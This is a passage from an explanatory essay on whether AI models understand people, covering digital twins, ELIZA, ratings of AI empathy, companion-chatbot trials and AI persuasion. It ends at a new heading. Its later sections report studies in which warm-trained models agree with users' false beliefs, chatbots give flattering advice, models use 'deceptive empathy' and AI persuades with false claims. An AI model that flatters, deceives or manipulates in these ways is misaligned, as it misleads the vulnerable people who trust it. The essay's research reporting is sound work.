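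More detailed interviews don't necessarily make better twins. Deng and colleagues interviewed 293 American homeowners about windows and doors, then tested whether twins could predict each person's reactions to real advertisements and marketing claims. The interviews had not mentioned these, which avoids much of the problem of answers already being in the data. Twins built from the interviews did better than those given only demographics. An AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions got longer and deeper answers than a fixed list of questions did, but the resulting twins were no better. Similarly, when Park's team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Either most of what people said was irrelevant to the test questions, or the models could not use it.

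The explanations that people and their twins gave in the homeowner study suggest that the twins' errors come partly from the models. People tended to react to an advertisement quickly and intuitively, while their twins reasoned toward an opinion. Adding the person's response to one similar task improved the twins' predictions of ratings, so an example of how someone reacts may help as much as a lot of conversation about what she is like.

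How the information is arranged also makes a small difference. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) reorganised the histories of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 under three headings: who the person is, how she makes decisions, and what she values. This raised accuracy over the raw survey answers by 1.27 percentage points on one small model and 1.19 on another. Most of the gain came from the values section and appeared when the twins predicted purchases. When Ye and colleagues weighted every task equally, the overall gain remained significant on only one of the two models. Kinzinger and Hartmann had found that raw histories worked better than a narrative summary, so summarising seems to help only when the summary keeps what matters for the question.

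### A test of depth about one person

Survey answers are a thin sample of an inner life. A twin could predict every one of Maria's opinions on banks, gun permits and the death penalty without having any idea why the words "at peace" stung. Her answers are also self-reports, which may be wrong about her reasons. A test of psychological depth should therefore use things that happen to her. With her consent, it might work like this:

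1. Maria gives a long interview and, if she is willing, her messages up to 1 March. Nothing from after that date goes into the record.
2. Over the next six months, somebody who makes no predictions writes questions about events before they happen, with four possible answers each. What will Maria do first when the estate agent's valuation arrives? What will upset her most on her mother's birthday?
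3. Four predictors answer before each event. They are a model with the full record, the same model with only her age, former job and recent bereavement, a close friend, and a stranger who has read the record.
4. After each event, the examiner notes what Maria did, or asks her privately how she felt and asks again two weeks later. If her account has changed, the question doesn't count.
5. A hundred other bereaved carers say how they would have acted or felt. Their most common answer to each question is the typical answer.

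Suppose 60 questions remain, and Maria gives the typical answer to 42 and a different answer to 18. The results below are invented. In them, the model with only basic facts always gives the typical answer.

| Predictor | Right when Maria was typical (of 42) | Right when she was not (of 18) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with basic facts | 42 | 0 | 70% |
| Model with full record | 41 | 5 | 77% |
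| Close friend | 34 | 12 | 77% |

The friend and the model with the full record were equally accurate overall. But the friend predicted 12 of the 18 occasions when Maria didn't do what most carers would do, while the model predicted 5. The friend also expected her to act unusually on some occasions when she didn't, perhaps because friends remember the striking stories.

The examiner has to report both columns. A predictor that always picked one of the three less common answers at random would get about 6 of the 18 departures right, more than the model did, but it would miss all 42 of the others. Scoring only the departures would therefore reward a predictor for assuming that Maria always gives an uncommon answer.

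Comparing the model with the stranger helps explain the model's result. If the stranger does about as well as the model and the friend beats both, the record probably lacks something the friend knows from years of phone calls. If the stranger beats the model, the information was in the record and the model failed to use it.

With only 18 departures, two equally good predictors could easily finish three apart by luck, so the examiner should repeat the test with perhaps 30 people. That would also allow a version of the shuffling test, in which the examiner scores the predictions about one participant against what happened to another.

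A good score would show only that the model can predict Maria, since it might be right for the wrong reasons. Some questions should therefore be about events where different motives would lead her to make different choices, such as her niece's request for help with the baby. The examiner could also change one important fact in a copy of the record, as in the rewording tests, and see whether the model changes the right predictions.

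How well a friend can predict Maria's answers is a better standard for a model than how consistently Maria answers the same questions. Even the long-term couples studied by Eyal and colleagues mostly failed to guess each other's exact answers when they could not ask. A model might therefore predict Maria's answers much less reliably than she repeats them and still know her as well as her friends do.

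## Why do people feel understood by a machine?

People seldom test whether someone can predict their behavior before feeling understood by that person. The feeling can come within minutes, and people had it with computers long before language models. The best-known early case is ELIZA, a typed-conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s.

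### What ELIZA did with a sentence

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the program in enough detail for readers to see that there was nothing mysterious about it. It worked in four steps:

1. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords in its dictionary, such as "you". If it found several, it used the one with the highest rank.
2. It tried to match the sentence to a template for that keyword. One template was (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words.
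3. It built a reply with a rule attached to the template, such as (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third piece of the user's sentence.
4. If it found no keyword, it typed a stock remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

Suppose Maria types, "It seems that you pity me." The template splits this into "It seems that", "you", "pity" and "me", and the program puts the third piece into its reply, "What makes you think I pity you". The rule works equally well with "hate" or "envy", because the program has no information about what these words mean.

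The most developed scripts for ELIZA made it respond roughly like a therapist who followed Carl Rogers. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says that she went for a long boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats," she assumes that he has a reason for asking. This assumption helps her keep what Weizenbaum called her "sense of being heard and understood". She also credits the therapist with background knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called the speaker's own contribution to the conversation.

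The end of his published example shows how much meaning a reader can add. Early on, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. Later she says that her father is afraid of everybody, and when the program asks what else comes to mind, she types "Bullies." The program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The question reads like a therapist's insight that the boyfriend is a bully too. But "bullies" probably matched no keyword, so the program reused her earlier remark and the reader made the connection.

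The example isn't a raw transcript, however. According to the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), earlier versions of the conversation differ from the published one, which Weizenbaum seems to have tidied up. Researchers found the original code among his papers in 2021, along with many unknown conversations, and *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) quotes one of them as saying that he had edited many of the conversations by hand. The published example is therefore better evidence of how the program worked than of how people talked to it.

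Weizenbaum recounted that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was only a program, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others coined the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit computers with more understanding than they have.

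The story suggests that the woman was willing to confide in ELIZA, but not that she thought it understood her. Someone typing about a private matter may want her boss to stop reading over her shoulder, whatever she thinks of the program. Weizenbaum also may not have intended to make people feel understood. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he built the program to study communication between people and machines, not to simulate a therapist.

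### Descriptions that fit nearly everyone

ELIZA used the person's own words, but people can find a description of themselves accurate even when it was written without any information about them. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students in his introductory psychology class a personality test and promised each of them a short personal sketch. A week later, each student received a page with their name on it, but all the pages contained the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book.

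The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average was 4.26, and only five students gave it less than 4. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer then revealed the trick. Three weeks later, he asked the students to recall their ratings. Half of the 16 students present who had given the sketch a 5 remembered giving it less.

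Forer pointed out that most psychological traits are present in everyone to some degree, so a statement can be true of a person without distinguishing her from anybody else. The ratio used earlier to weigh evidence about Maria's motives makes this precise:

strength of evidence = probability that Maria agrees if the statement is based on her ÷ probability that she agrees if it is meant for anyone

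Of the 39 students, 38 accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The bottom of the ratio is therefore about 0.97, and the top can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed about 1.03. Maria's agreement would be almost no evidence that the author knew anything about her. Only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, so agreement with that statement could favour personal knowledge by up to 3.25 to one. But Maria can't calculate these ratios from her own reaction, because she would need to know how other people react. As Forer noted, asking people to confirm descriptions of themselves assumes that they understand others too.

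Chatbots can do more than Forer's sketch, because they respond to what the person has written. But a reply can contain personal details and still get much of its effect from statements that would suit almost anyone in the same position. "It makes sense that you feel relieved and heartbroken at once" would suit many bereaved carers, but Maria might well feel that somebody had finally seen what she was going through.

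There is some evidence that supportive replies from models are unusually alike. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, people and four language models comforted an AI system that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job. For each message, the researchers found the most similar message that another supporter had written in the same scenario, and used it to calculate novelty:

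novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest message

The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, compared with about 0.44 for a random sample of people. People whose conversations scored in the top tenth for empathic communication averaged between 0.35 and 0.38, so they also wrote more alike than most people did. Standard phrasing may therefore be part of what makes a reply sound empathic, and models use it even more consistently than skilled people do.

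An examiner could check how personal a reply is by giving Maria five replies, one written for her and four for other bereaved carers, with names and obvious facts removed. If she couldn't pick out her own more often than one time in five, the reply she felt fit her would probably fit other bereaved carers too.

### AI replies get higher ratings, and the AI label lowers them

When raters don't know who wrote a reply, they usually find the AI's more empathic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared AI and human replies to real patients' questions. Raters found the AI's replies significantly more empathic in 13 of them. The other two, both about skin conditions, favoured the dermatologists. Across the 13 studies whose results could be combined, ChatGPT's average lead was 0.87 standard deviations, or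 roughly two points on a ten-point scale. This means a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

But no rater in these studies was the patient who had asked the question. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, most often a single question about how empathic the reply was. The one that used a validated questionnaire found that ChatGPT-3.5 led neurologists by only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Length also seems to matter. In one study, ChatGPT's full replies got significantly higher ratings than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not. Only two studies had clinicians answer their own patients with access to their records, and several others used answers that doctors had given to strangers on public forums. The models were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer ones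 have replaced.

People rate a reply lower when they are told that an AI wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, mainly when the replies stressed shared feeling and care. Some participants suspected, unprompted, that a human had used AI to help write the reply, and they rated it lower too.

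People also tend to choose human empathy when they can. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues would even wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's at once. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied such choices in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, without deceiving anyone about who had written the replies. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and read and rated a reply from that deck. In the fourth study, participants described experiences of their own, chose a source for each reply, and rated the replies written for them. GPT-4o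 wrote the AI replies in the studies that used new ones.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and others picked for quality | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | Online participants, about real experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 |

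The last column shows the lead in an overall rating for the first study, and in how heard the replies made people feel for the others. The preference for humans was mild, since people with no preference would have chosen them half the time. In the fourth study, about a quarter of participants chose the AI for most of their experiences. People rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, and they may have chosen the AI for situations where they expected it to do well.

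### How all three findings can be true

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, describes the results as "two dueling effects and a paradox". The two effects are compatible because the experiments hold different things constant. In the healthcare studies, the text differed and nearly all raters didn't know the source. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, AI wrote every reply and only the label differed. When both the text and the label differ, as in the work of Wenger and colleagues, the two effects combine:

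AI's lead with honest labels = its lead when nobody knows the source − what the AI label costs it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without labels people rate AI replies 5.8 out of 7 and human replies 5.0, and that labelling a reply as AI lowers its rating by 0.5. Honestly labelled AI replies would still rate higher, at 5.3, but the same text would get 5.8 if people believed a human had written it. Although this formula is too simple, because the label lowers ratings more when a reply claims to share the person's feelings, it explains why results vary. When Wenger and colleagues used human replies picked for quality, the AI's lead fell from over 0.8 to about 0.2. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by honestly labelled AI and human replies, so the advantage of the AI's text and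 the effect of the label seem to have cancelled out.

People's choice of the source they rate lower may not be a paradox, because they choose before they have seen the reply and may want something that its wording can't provide. Maria might find a chatbot's message more comforting than her neighbour's awkward card and still prefer to get the card, because it shows that her neighbour thought of her. The preference for humans may also have little to do with empathy, since people are often wary of advice from AI in general.

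Perry argues that one reason to prefer human empathy is that the effort it takes shows the recipient that she matters. Wenger and colleagues found partial support for this. The more effort people thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it, and in two of the studies this link was stronger for human replies. Yet on average, people thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans had. They may have judged effort by the text, or answered as if the AI were a person.

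None of these human replies came from anyone who knew the participant. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, suggests that people might accept less skilful empathy from a close friend. Joshua Wenger adds that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, a situation the experiments didn't test because they always offered both a human and an AI.

### Why ratings can't measure understanding

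If someone says that a reply made her feel understood, that is good evidence of how she felt but much weaker evidence that whoever wrote the reply understood her. People can give high ratings without being understood, as Forer's students did when they rated a sketch whose author had used nothing about them. Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to a reply's accuracy. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, they fell when the label changed.

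Even in people, expressing empathy well is largely separate from having the feeling or insight to express. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, 968 Americans filled in questionnaires about how empathic they were and then had three conversations each with the AI system that played a person in trouble. Language models scored what they wrote on the six behaviours in the Lend an Ear framework. The questionnaire answers accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in these scores (R² between 0.000 and 0.004), so people who described themselves as highly empathic communicated no more empathically than anyone else.

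Their impressions of particular conversations were no better. After a conversation, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood their partner's pain, but by the models' ratings only 9% had. Strict ratings may explain part of that gap, but not why people who thought they had done well scored no higher than people who thought they had done badly (R² below 0.001). The researchers call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but fail to express it.

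Brief coaching improved expression without trying to change what people felt. After each of the first two conversations, an AI coach gave some participants about 120 words of feedback, mostly suggesting that they validate emotions, ask more questions and give less advice. Their overall scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations relative to uncoached participants. Independent readers tended to prefer the conversations that the models scored higher, so the scores reflected something people value.

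This study's main weakness as evidence about feelings is that both measures of empathy were self-reports, and people who call themselves empathic may not feel more for others than anyone else does. The partner was also a program playing a role, so nobody could check whether a supporter had understood a real person. But the coaching result doesn't depend on the self-reports. If people can learn to sound more empathic from a few sentences of advice, a model can learn it from millions of examples, and sounding empathic shows little about what either has understood.

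### Measuring the depth of a story

A story can also make readers feel that its author understands people. Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure this. They collected 143 criteria from 95 books and articles about how readers respond to stories, and merged them into the five components of their Psychological Depth Scale:

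- **Emotion provocation** is how strongly the story makes the reader feel something.
- **Empathy** is how far the reader identifies with the characters and shares their experiences.
- **Engagement** is how well the story holds the reader's attention.
- **Authenticity** is how far the story seems to express real human experience.
- **Narrative complexity** is how rich and intricate the plot and characters are.

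Five students with an interest in literature or psychology rated 97 stories, averaging about 450 words, on each component from 1 to 5. Amateurs on a Reddit forum wrote some of the stories from given premises, and five language models wrote the rest from premises on the same forum. The students' agreement averaged 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to weighted kappa. Harel-Canada and colleagues consider this substantial. It shows that the students reacted to the stories in similar ways. Forer's students also reacted similarly to one another.

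GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models, and the table compares its stories with those that got the most votes on Reddit.

| Component | GPT-4 | Top Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion provocation | 3.53 | 3.65 |
| Empathy | 3.68 | 2.95 |
| Engagement | 3.94 | 3.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Narrative complexity | 3.80 | 2.95 |

Only the differences in empathy and narrative complexity were statistically significant. The smaller models generally scored lower than GPT-4, at around 2.5 to 3. The students identified GPT-4 as a machine only 27% of the time, so dislike of AI probably didn't lower its scores much.

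The human writers were popular amateurs, and a comparison with professionals gave the opposite result. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a study of stories averaging about 1,400 words, in which professional writers did three to ten times better than language models on a test of creativity. They suggest that the study's longer stories and simpler prompts may have put the models at a disadvantage.

The scale is designed to measure a story's effect on readers. Even its authenticity score measures only whether the story seems true to life to these readers, who may never have had the experience it describes. A story about a daughter who jokes at her mother's funeral might make Maria's friend cry, yet seem false to Maria because the daughter's grief appears too predictably in the last paragraph. The friend would give it a high score for empathy and perhaps authenticity too. Her scores would describe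 her own reaction correctly, but Maria would be the better judge of whether the story was right about carers like her.

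## What goes wrong when apparent understanding is trusted?

Suppose Maria tells a chatbot about her mother every evening, and its replies make her feel understood. She might think it understands more than it does, and turn down a good offer for the house because it agreed with her that the market is poor. Or she might underestimate its abilities by assuming that a program without feelings can't influence hers.

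The first mistake matters because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. In another study it cites, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, but the ability to reject bad reasons is little protection when the reasons sound good and the model has misread the person.

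### Good at sympathy, uneven at therapy

Therapy requires both sympathy and insight into a particular client, and psychologists have a scale that scores the two separately. Arthur Herbener and colleagues used it to score a chatbot in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026). Sixty-five university students with mild or moderate distress, such as anxiety about presentations, each had one 30-minute session with it. The chatbot delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits (Dolan, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, 2026). A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and moved the chatbot from one phase of the session to the next.

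Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where the maximum is 66 and 40 counts as competent. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. For comparison, the researchers combined 18 earlier studies of human therapists scored on the same scale. The therapists averaged 40.3 and the chatbot 38.1, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Against the six studies with the best methods, the gap was only 0.08 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The chatbot scored above the average in the five studies of medium quality, so the therapists' overall lead must have come mostly from the weakest studies.

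The chatbot did better than the therapists at expressing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. It did worse at identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding clients towards their own discoveries, and adapting its techniques to the individual. This combination makes the first mistake easy to make, because a client notices empathy at once but can't easily tell that the chatbot would have suggested the same exercise to anybody.

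The comparison with therapists is indirect because the therapists had treated other clients in other studies. The raters also knew they were scoring an AI, and psychologists designed the scale for recordings rather than text. Herbener told Dolan that skill in delivering therapy is not the same as effectiveness. He also suggested that assessing chatbots may require new methods that account for their tendency to agree too much, since a therapist often has to challenge what a client believes.

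### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model sound warmer also makes it less accurate. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They then gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

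The warm versions made more errors in all four areas, with increases from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was 7.43. The gap widened when users expressed sadness or stated a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
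| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. In one example, a user felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the belief, while the warm one replied that it was sorry and agreed. In another example, from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, a user asked a warm model whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. The model called coughing "an interesting response" and didn't identify the claim as a hoax.

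To check whether any retraining would have damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on general knowledge. So most of the warm models had probably not lost the knowledge they needed. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and the models learned both habits together.

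This is bad for someone in Maria's position, who probably wants warmth most when she is sad. But the main tests covered facts, not people's motives, and the models were already old by late 2026. Companies may also train their models more carefully, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect. When they simply instructed models to be warm, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

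Akbulut and colleagues describe studies by Myra Cheng and others, which found that models gave more flattering personal advice than people did, and that flattering advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. If a chatbot keeps telling Maria that her brother is entirely in the wrong, she may feel supported but be less willing to call him.

### Does relying on a chatbot make people lonelier?

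In early 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a trial of daily chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

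People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether either change would have happened anyway. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than choosing their own topics did.

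*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that used the steering method described earlier to vary how much Llama-3.1-70B behaved like someone seeking a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, the relationship-seeking versions scored 10 points higher than the aloof ones for making people feel connected and understood. They also left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended.

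The researchers had therefore made people feel more understood by adjusting the strength of a single vector. That feeling faded over the month, while sadness at parting grew. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Overall, the companion made no difference to loneliness or relationships.

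How close people feel to a chatbot may not depend much on what information it has about them. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model on five consecutive days. Some models had a summary of the person's earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long questionnaire, and some had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the model depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it had a summary.

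Evidence over longer periods is less reassuring but also weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The size of this indirect link is the product of its two steps:

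indirect link = (chatbot use to time with people) × (time with people to well-being) ≈ −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a very small difference. The same survey measured both time with people and later well-being, so unhappy people may simply have gone out less.

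An average can hide serious harm to a few people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1,500 in every million. The figure doesn't measure how many of them the attachment harmed.

### Influence without care

A chatbot can help manipulate a person without feeling anything for her or wishing her well. If Maria's brother asks a model to write messages that will get her to sign the papers, the model only has to produce words that persuade her. Someone who is sure that chatbots understand nothing may overlook this risk.

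*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in changing opinions, in percentage points |
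|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

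Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly by supplying more information, so its win doesn't show that it had deep insight into anyone. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (r = 0.05).

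Research is mixed on whether knowing about a person makes it easier to persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues describe one study in which tailoring political arguments to people's backgrounds or attitudes added little, and another in which messages matched to people's personalities were clearly more persuasive. A model may therefore be able to influence Maria without knowing much about her.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. But these were single conversations with strangers, and a chatbot that Maria talks to every evening has many more chances to influence her. She would be safer asking what it is steering her to do than whether it really understands her.

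Dismissing chatbots can also deprive people of useful help. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, warn against treating chatbots as companions, but they also cite a national randomised trial in which one trained with experts' help reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. That result didn't depend on whether the chatbot had feelings. For someone who can't afford a therapist or faces a long wait, refusing such a program because it doesn't "really" understand could be a serious mistake.

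### Does unfelt empathy wrong the person who receives it?

Even if Maria judged the chatbot's abilities perfectly, one might still object that she deserves sympathy from someone who feels it. Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, make this objection with a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience she wanted, such as making a friend or writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests they want to have friends and not just to feel as if they do. Applied to empathy, the argument is:

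1. People value having others care about them, not only the feeling that others care.
2. An AI without feelings can provide the feeling that someone cares, but it doesn't care.
3. So someone who relies on such an AI for empathy lacks something she values, even if she never notices.

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, puts more weight on how people feel when they receive empathy. The researchers point out that people often tire of giving empathy, avoid giving it to strangers and favour their own group. ChatGPT didn't seem to do any of this when they informally tested an early version. People may also tell a machine more, because they worry less about being judged. But the researchers also warn that someone used to tireless sympathy might lose patience with friends, and that unconditional sympathy might encourage a person to go on mistreating others. In *AI Alarmism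 Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Daryl Cameron call themselves "cautious optimists".

The comparison with Nozick's machine is weaker when people know they are talking to a program. The person in the tank believes her friends are real, but Maria knows that no human is writing the replies. She isn't wronged when a novel written for strangers comforts her. The argument is much stronger against a service that hides its use of AI or encourages her to believe that the AI loves her. The two sides largely agree that hiding it is wrong, since Inzlicht and colleagues call empathic AI without transparency "dishonest and manipulative".

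Maria could also lose something without being deceived, if the chatbot took the place of people who would have cared about her. The Character.AI survey gives only weak evidence that this might happen. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests another possible harm. When a person shows empathy, the recipient learns something about how close the two of them are and what to expect from that person later. A neighbour who sits with Maria in January will probably answer the phone in March. If Maria concludes from a chatbot's sympathy that it will also be there later, she may neglect the neighbour and then find that the company has changed or withdrawn the chatbot.

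Adults can compare a chatbot with people who have cared about them. Children have less to compare it with, and Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, has long worried about them. In *Authenticity in the Age of Digital Companions* (2007), she wrote about toys and robots that present themselves as having feelings and needs. Children had once told her that people differ from computers because people have emotions, and such toys blurred that distinction. She worries that children might think a toy loves them, and that they might also come to think it doesn't matter whether affection is real, as long as it is convincing.

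Turkle studied much simpler machines, and the trials by Fang, Kirk and their colleagues can't show whether she is right because they tested adults. But the question is no longer hypothetical. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion.

### What a model can truthfully say

"I know how you feel" can mean that the speaker knows what the feeling is like or has correctly identified it. If an AI feels nothing, it probably can't know what grief is like. It may have identified Maria's feeling correctly, but it usually can't be sure. OrthoAtlanta's *AI Therapist?* describes a study in which three psychologists reviewed practice therapy sessions with versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. The problems they found included generic advice and "deceptive empathy", in which a model used phrases like "I understand" without truly grasping emotions.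 According to Asianet Newsable's *Serious risks in using AI chatbots for mental health support*, the generic advice often ignored a person's behaviour and circumstances.

We can't tell from transcripts alone whether a model had functional understanding when it wrote "I understand". But the phrase is unhelpful either way, because Maria can't tell from it what feelings the model attributes to her, so she can't correct any mistakes. The table compares the phrase with other things a model might write.

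| Reply | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| "I feel your pain." | The model has feelings and shares hers. |
| "I know how you feel." | The model knows what her feeling is like, or has at least identified it correctly. |
| "Many carers feel relieved and guilty." | Carers often do, whether or not Maria does. |
| "You said you're relieved, but that 'at peace' made you angry. I suspect it hid how hard those months were, though I'm not sure. Is that part of it?" | Maria said both things, and the model has some reason for its guess but not a strong one. |

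The last reply separates what Maria said from what the model inferred and invites her to correct the inference. Asking her should also make the model more accurate, since in the experiments with couples, asking people worked much better than imagining their point of view. The reply may lose little warmth, since in the experiment that Harvard's D3 described, the AI label hardly affected ratings of messages that showed understanding.

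If a model says "I'm not sure" about everything, Maria can't tell its strong inferences from its weak ones. Most of the guesses it calls likely should turn out to be right, and they should be right more often than the guesses it calls uncertain.

Developers' guidelines ask for both warmth and honesty. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. But OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, also tells models not to pretend to be human or to have feelings. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out even white lies. It discusses someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes clear what wasn't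 clear at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. By that standard, a model shouldn't tell Maria that her mother's last months were peaceful if they weren't. It could truthfully tell her that feeling relieved after six years of nursing doesn't mean she loved her mother any less.

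## How could a system be built to understand people better?

A model's inferences about Maria still have to be correct, even if it shows them to her along with its level of confidence. Researchers have tried to improve these inferences by giving systems an explicit theory of emotion, training them on conversations with simulated people, and giving them longer records of the person. Some have also proposed systems with something like feelings of their own.

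### Inferring feelings from goals

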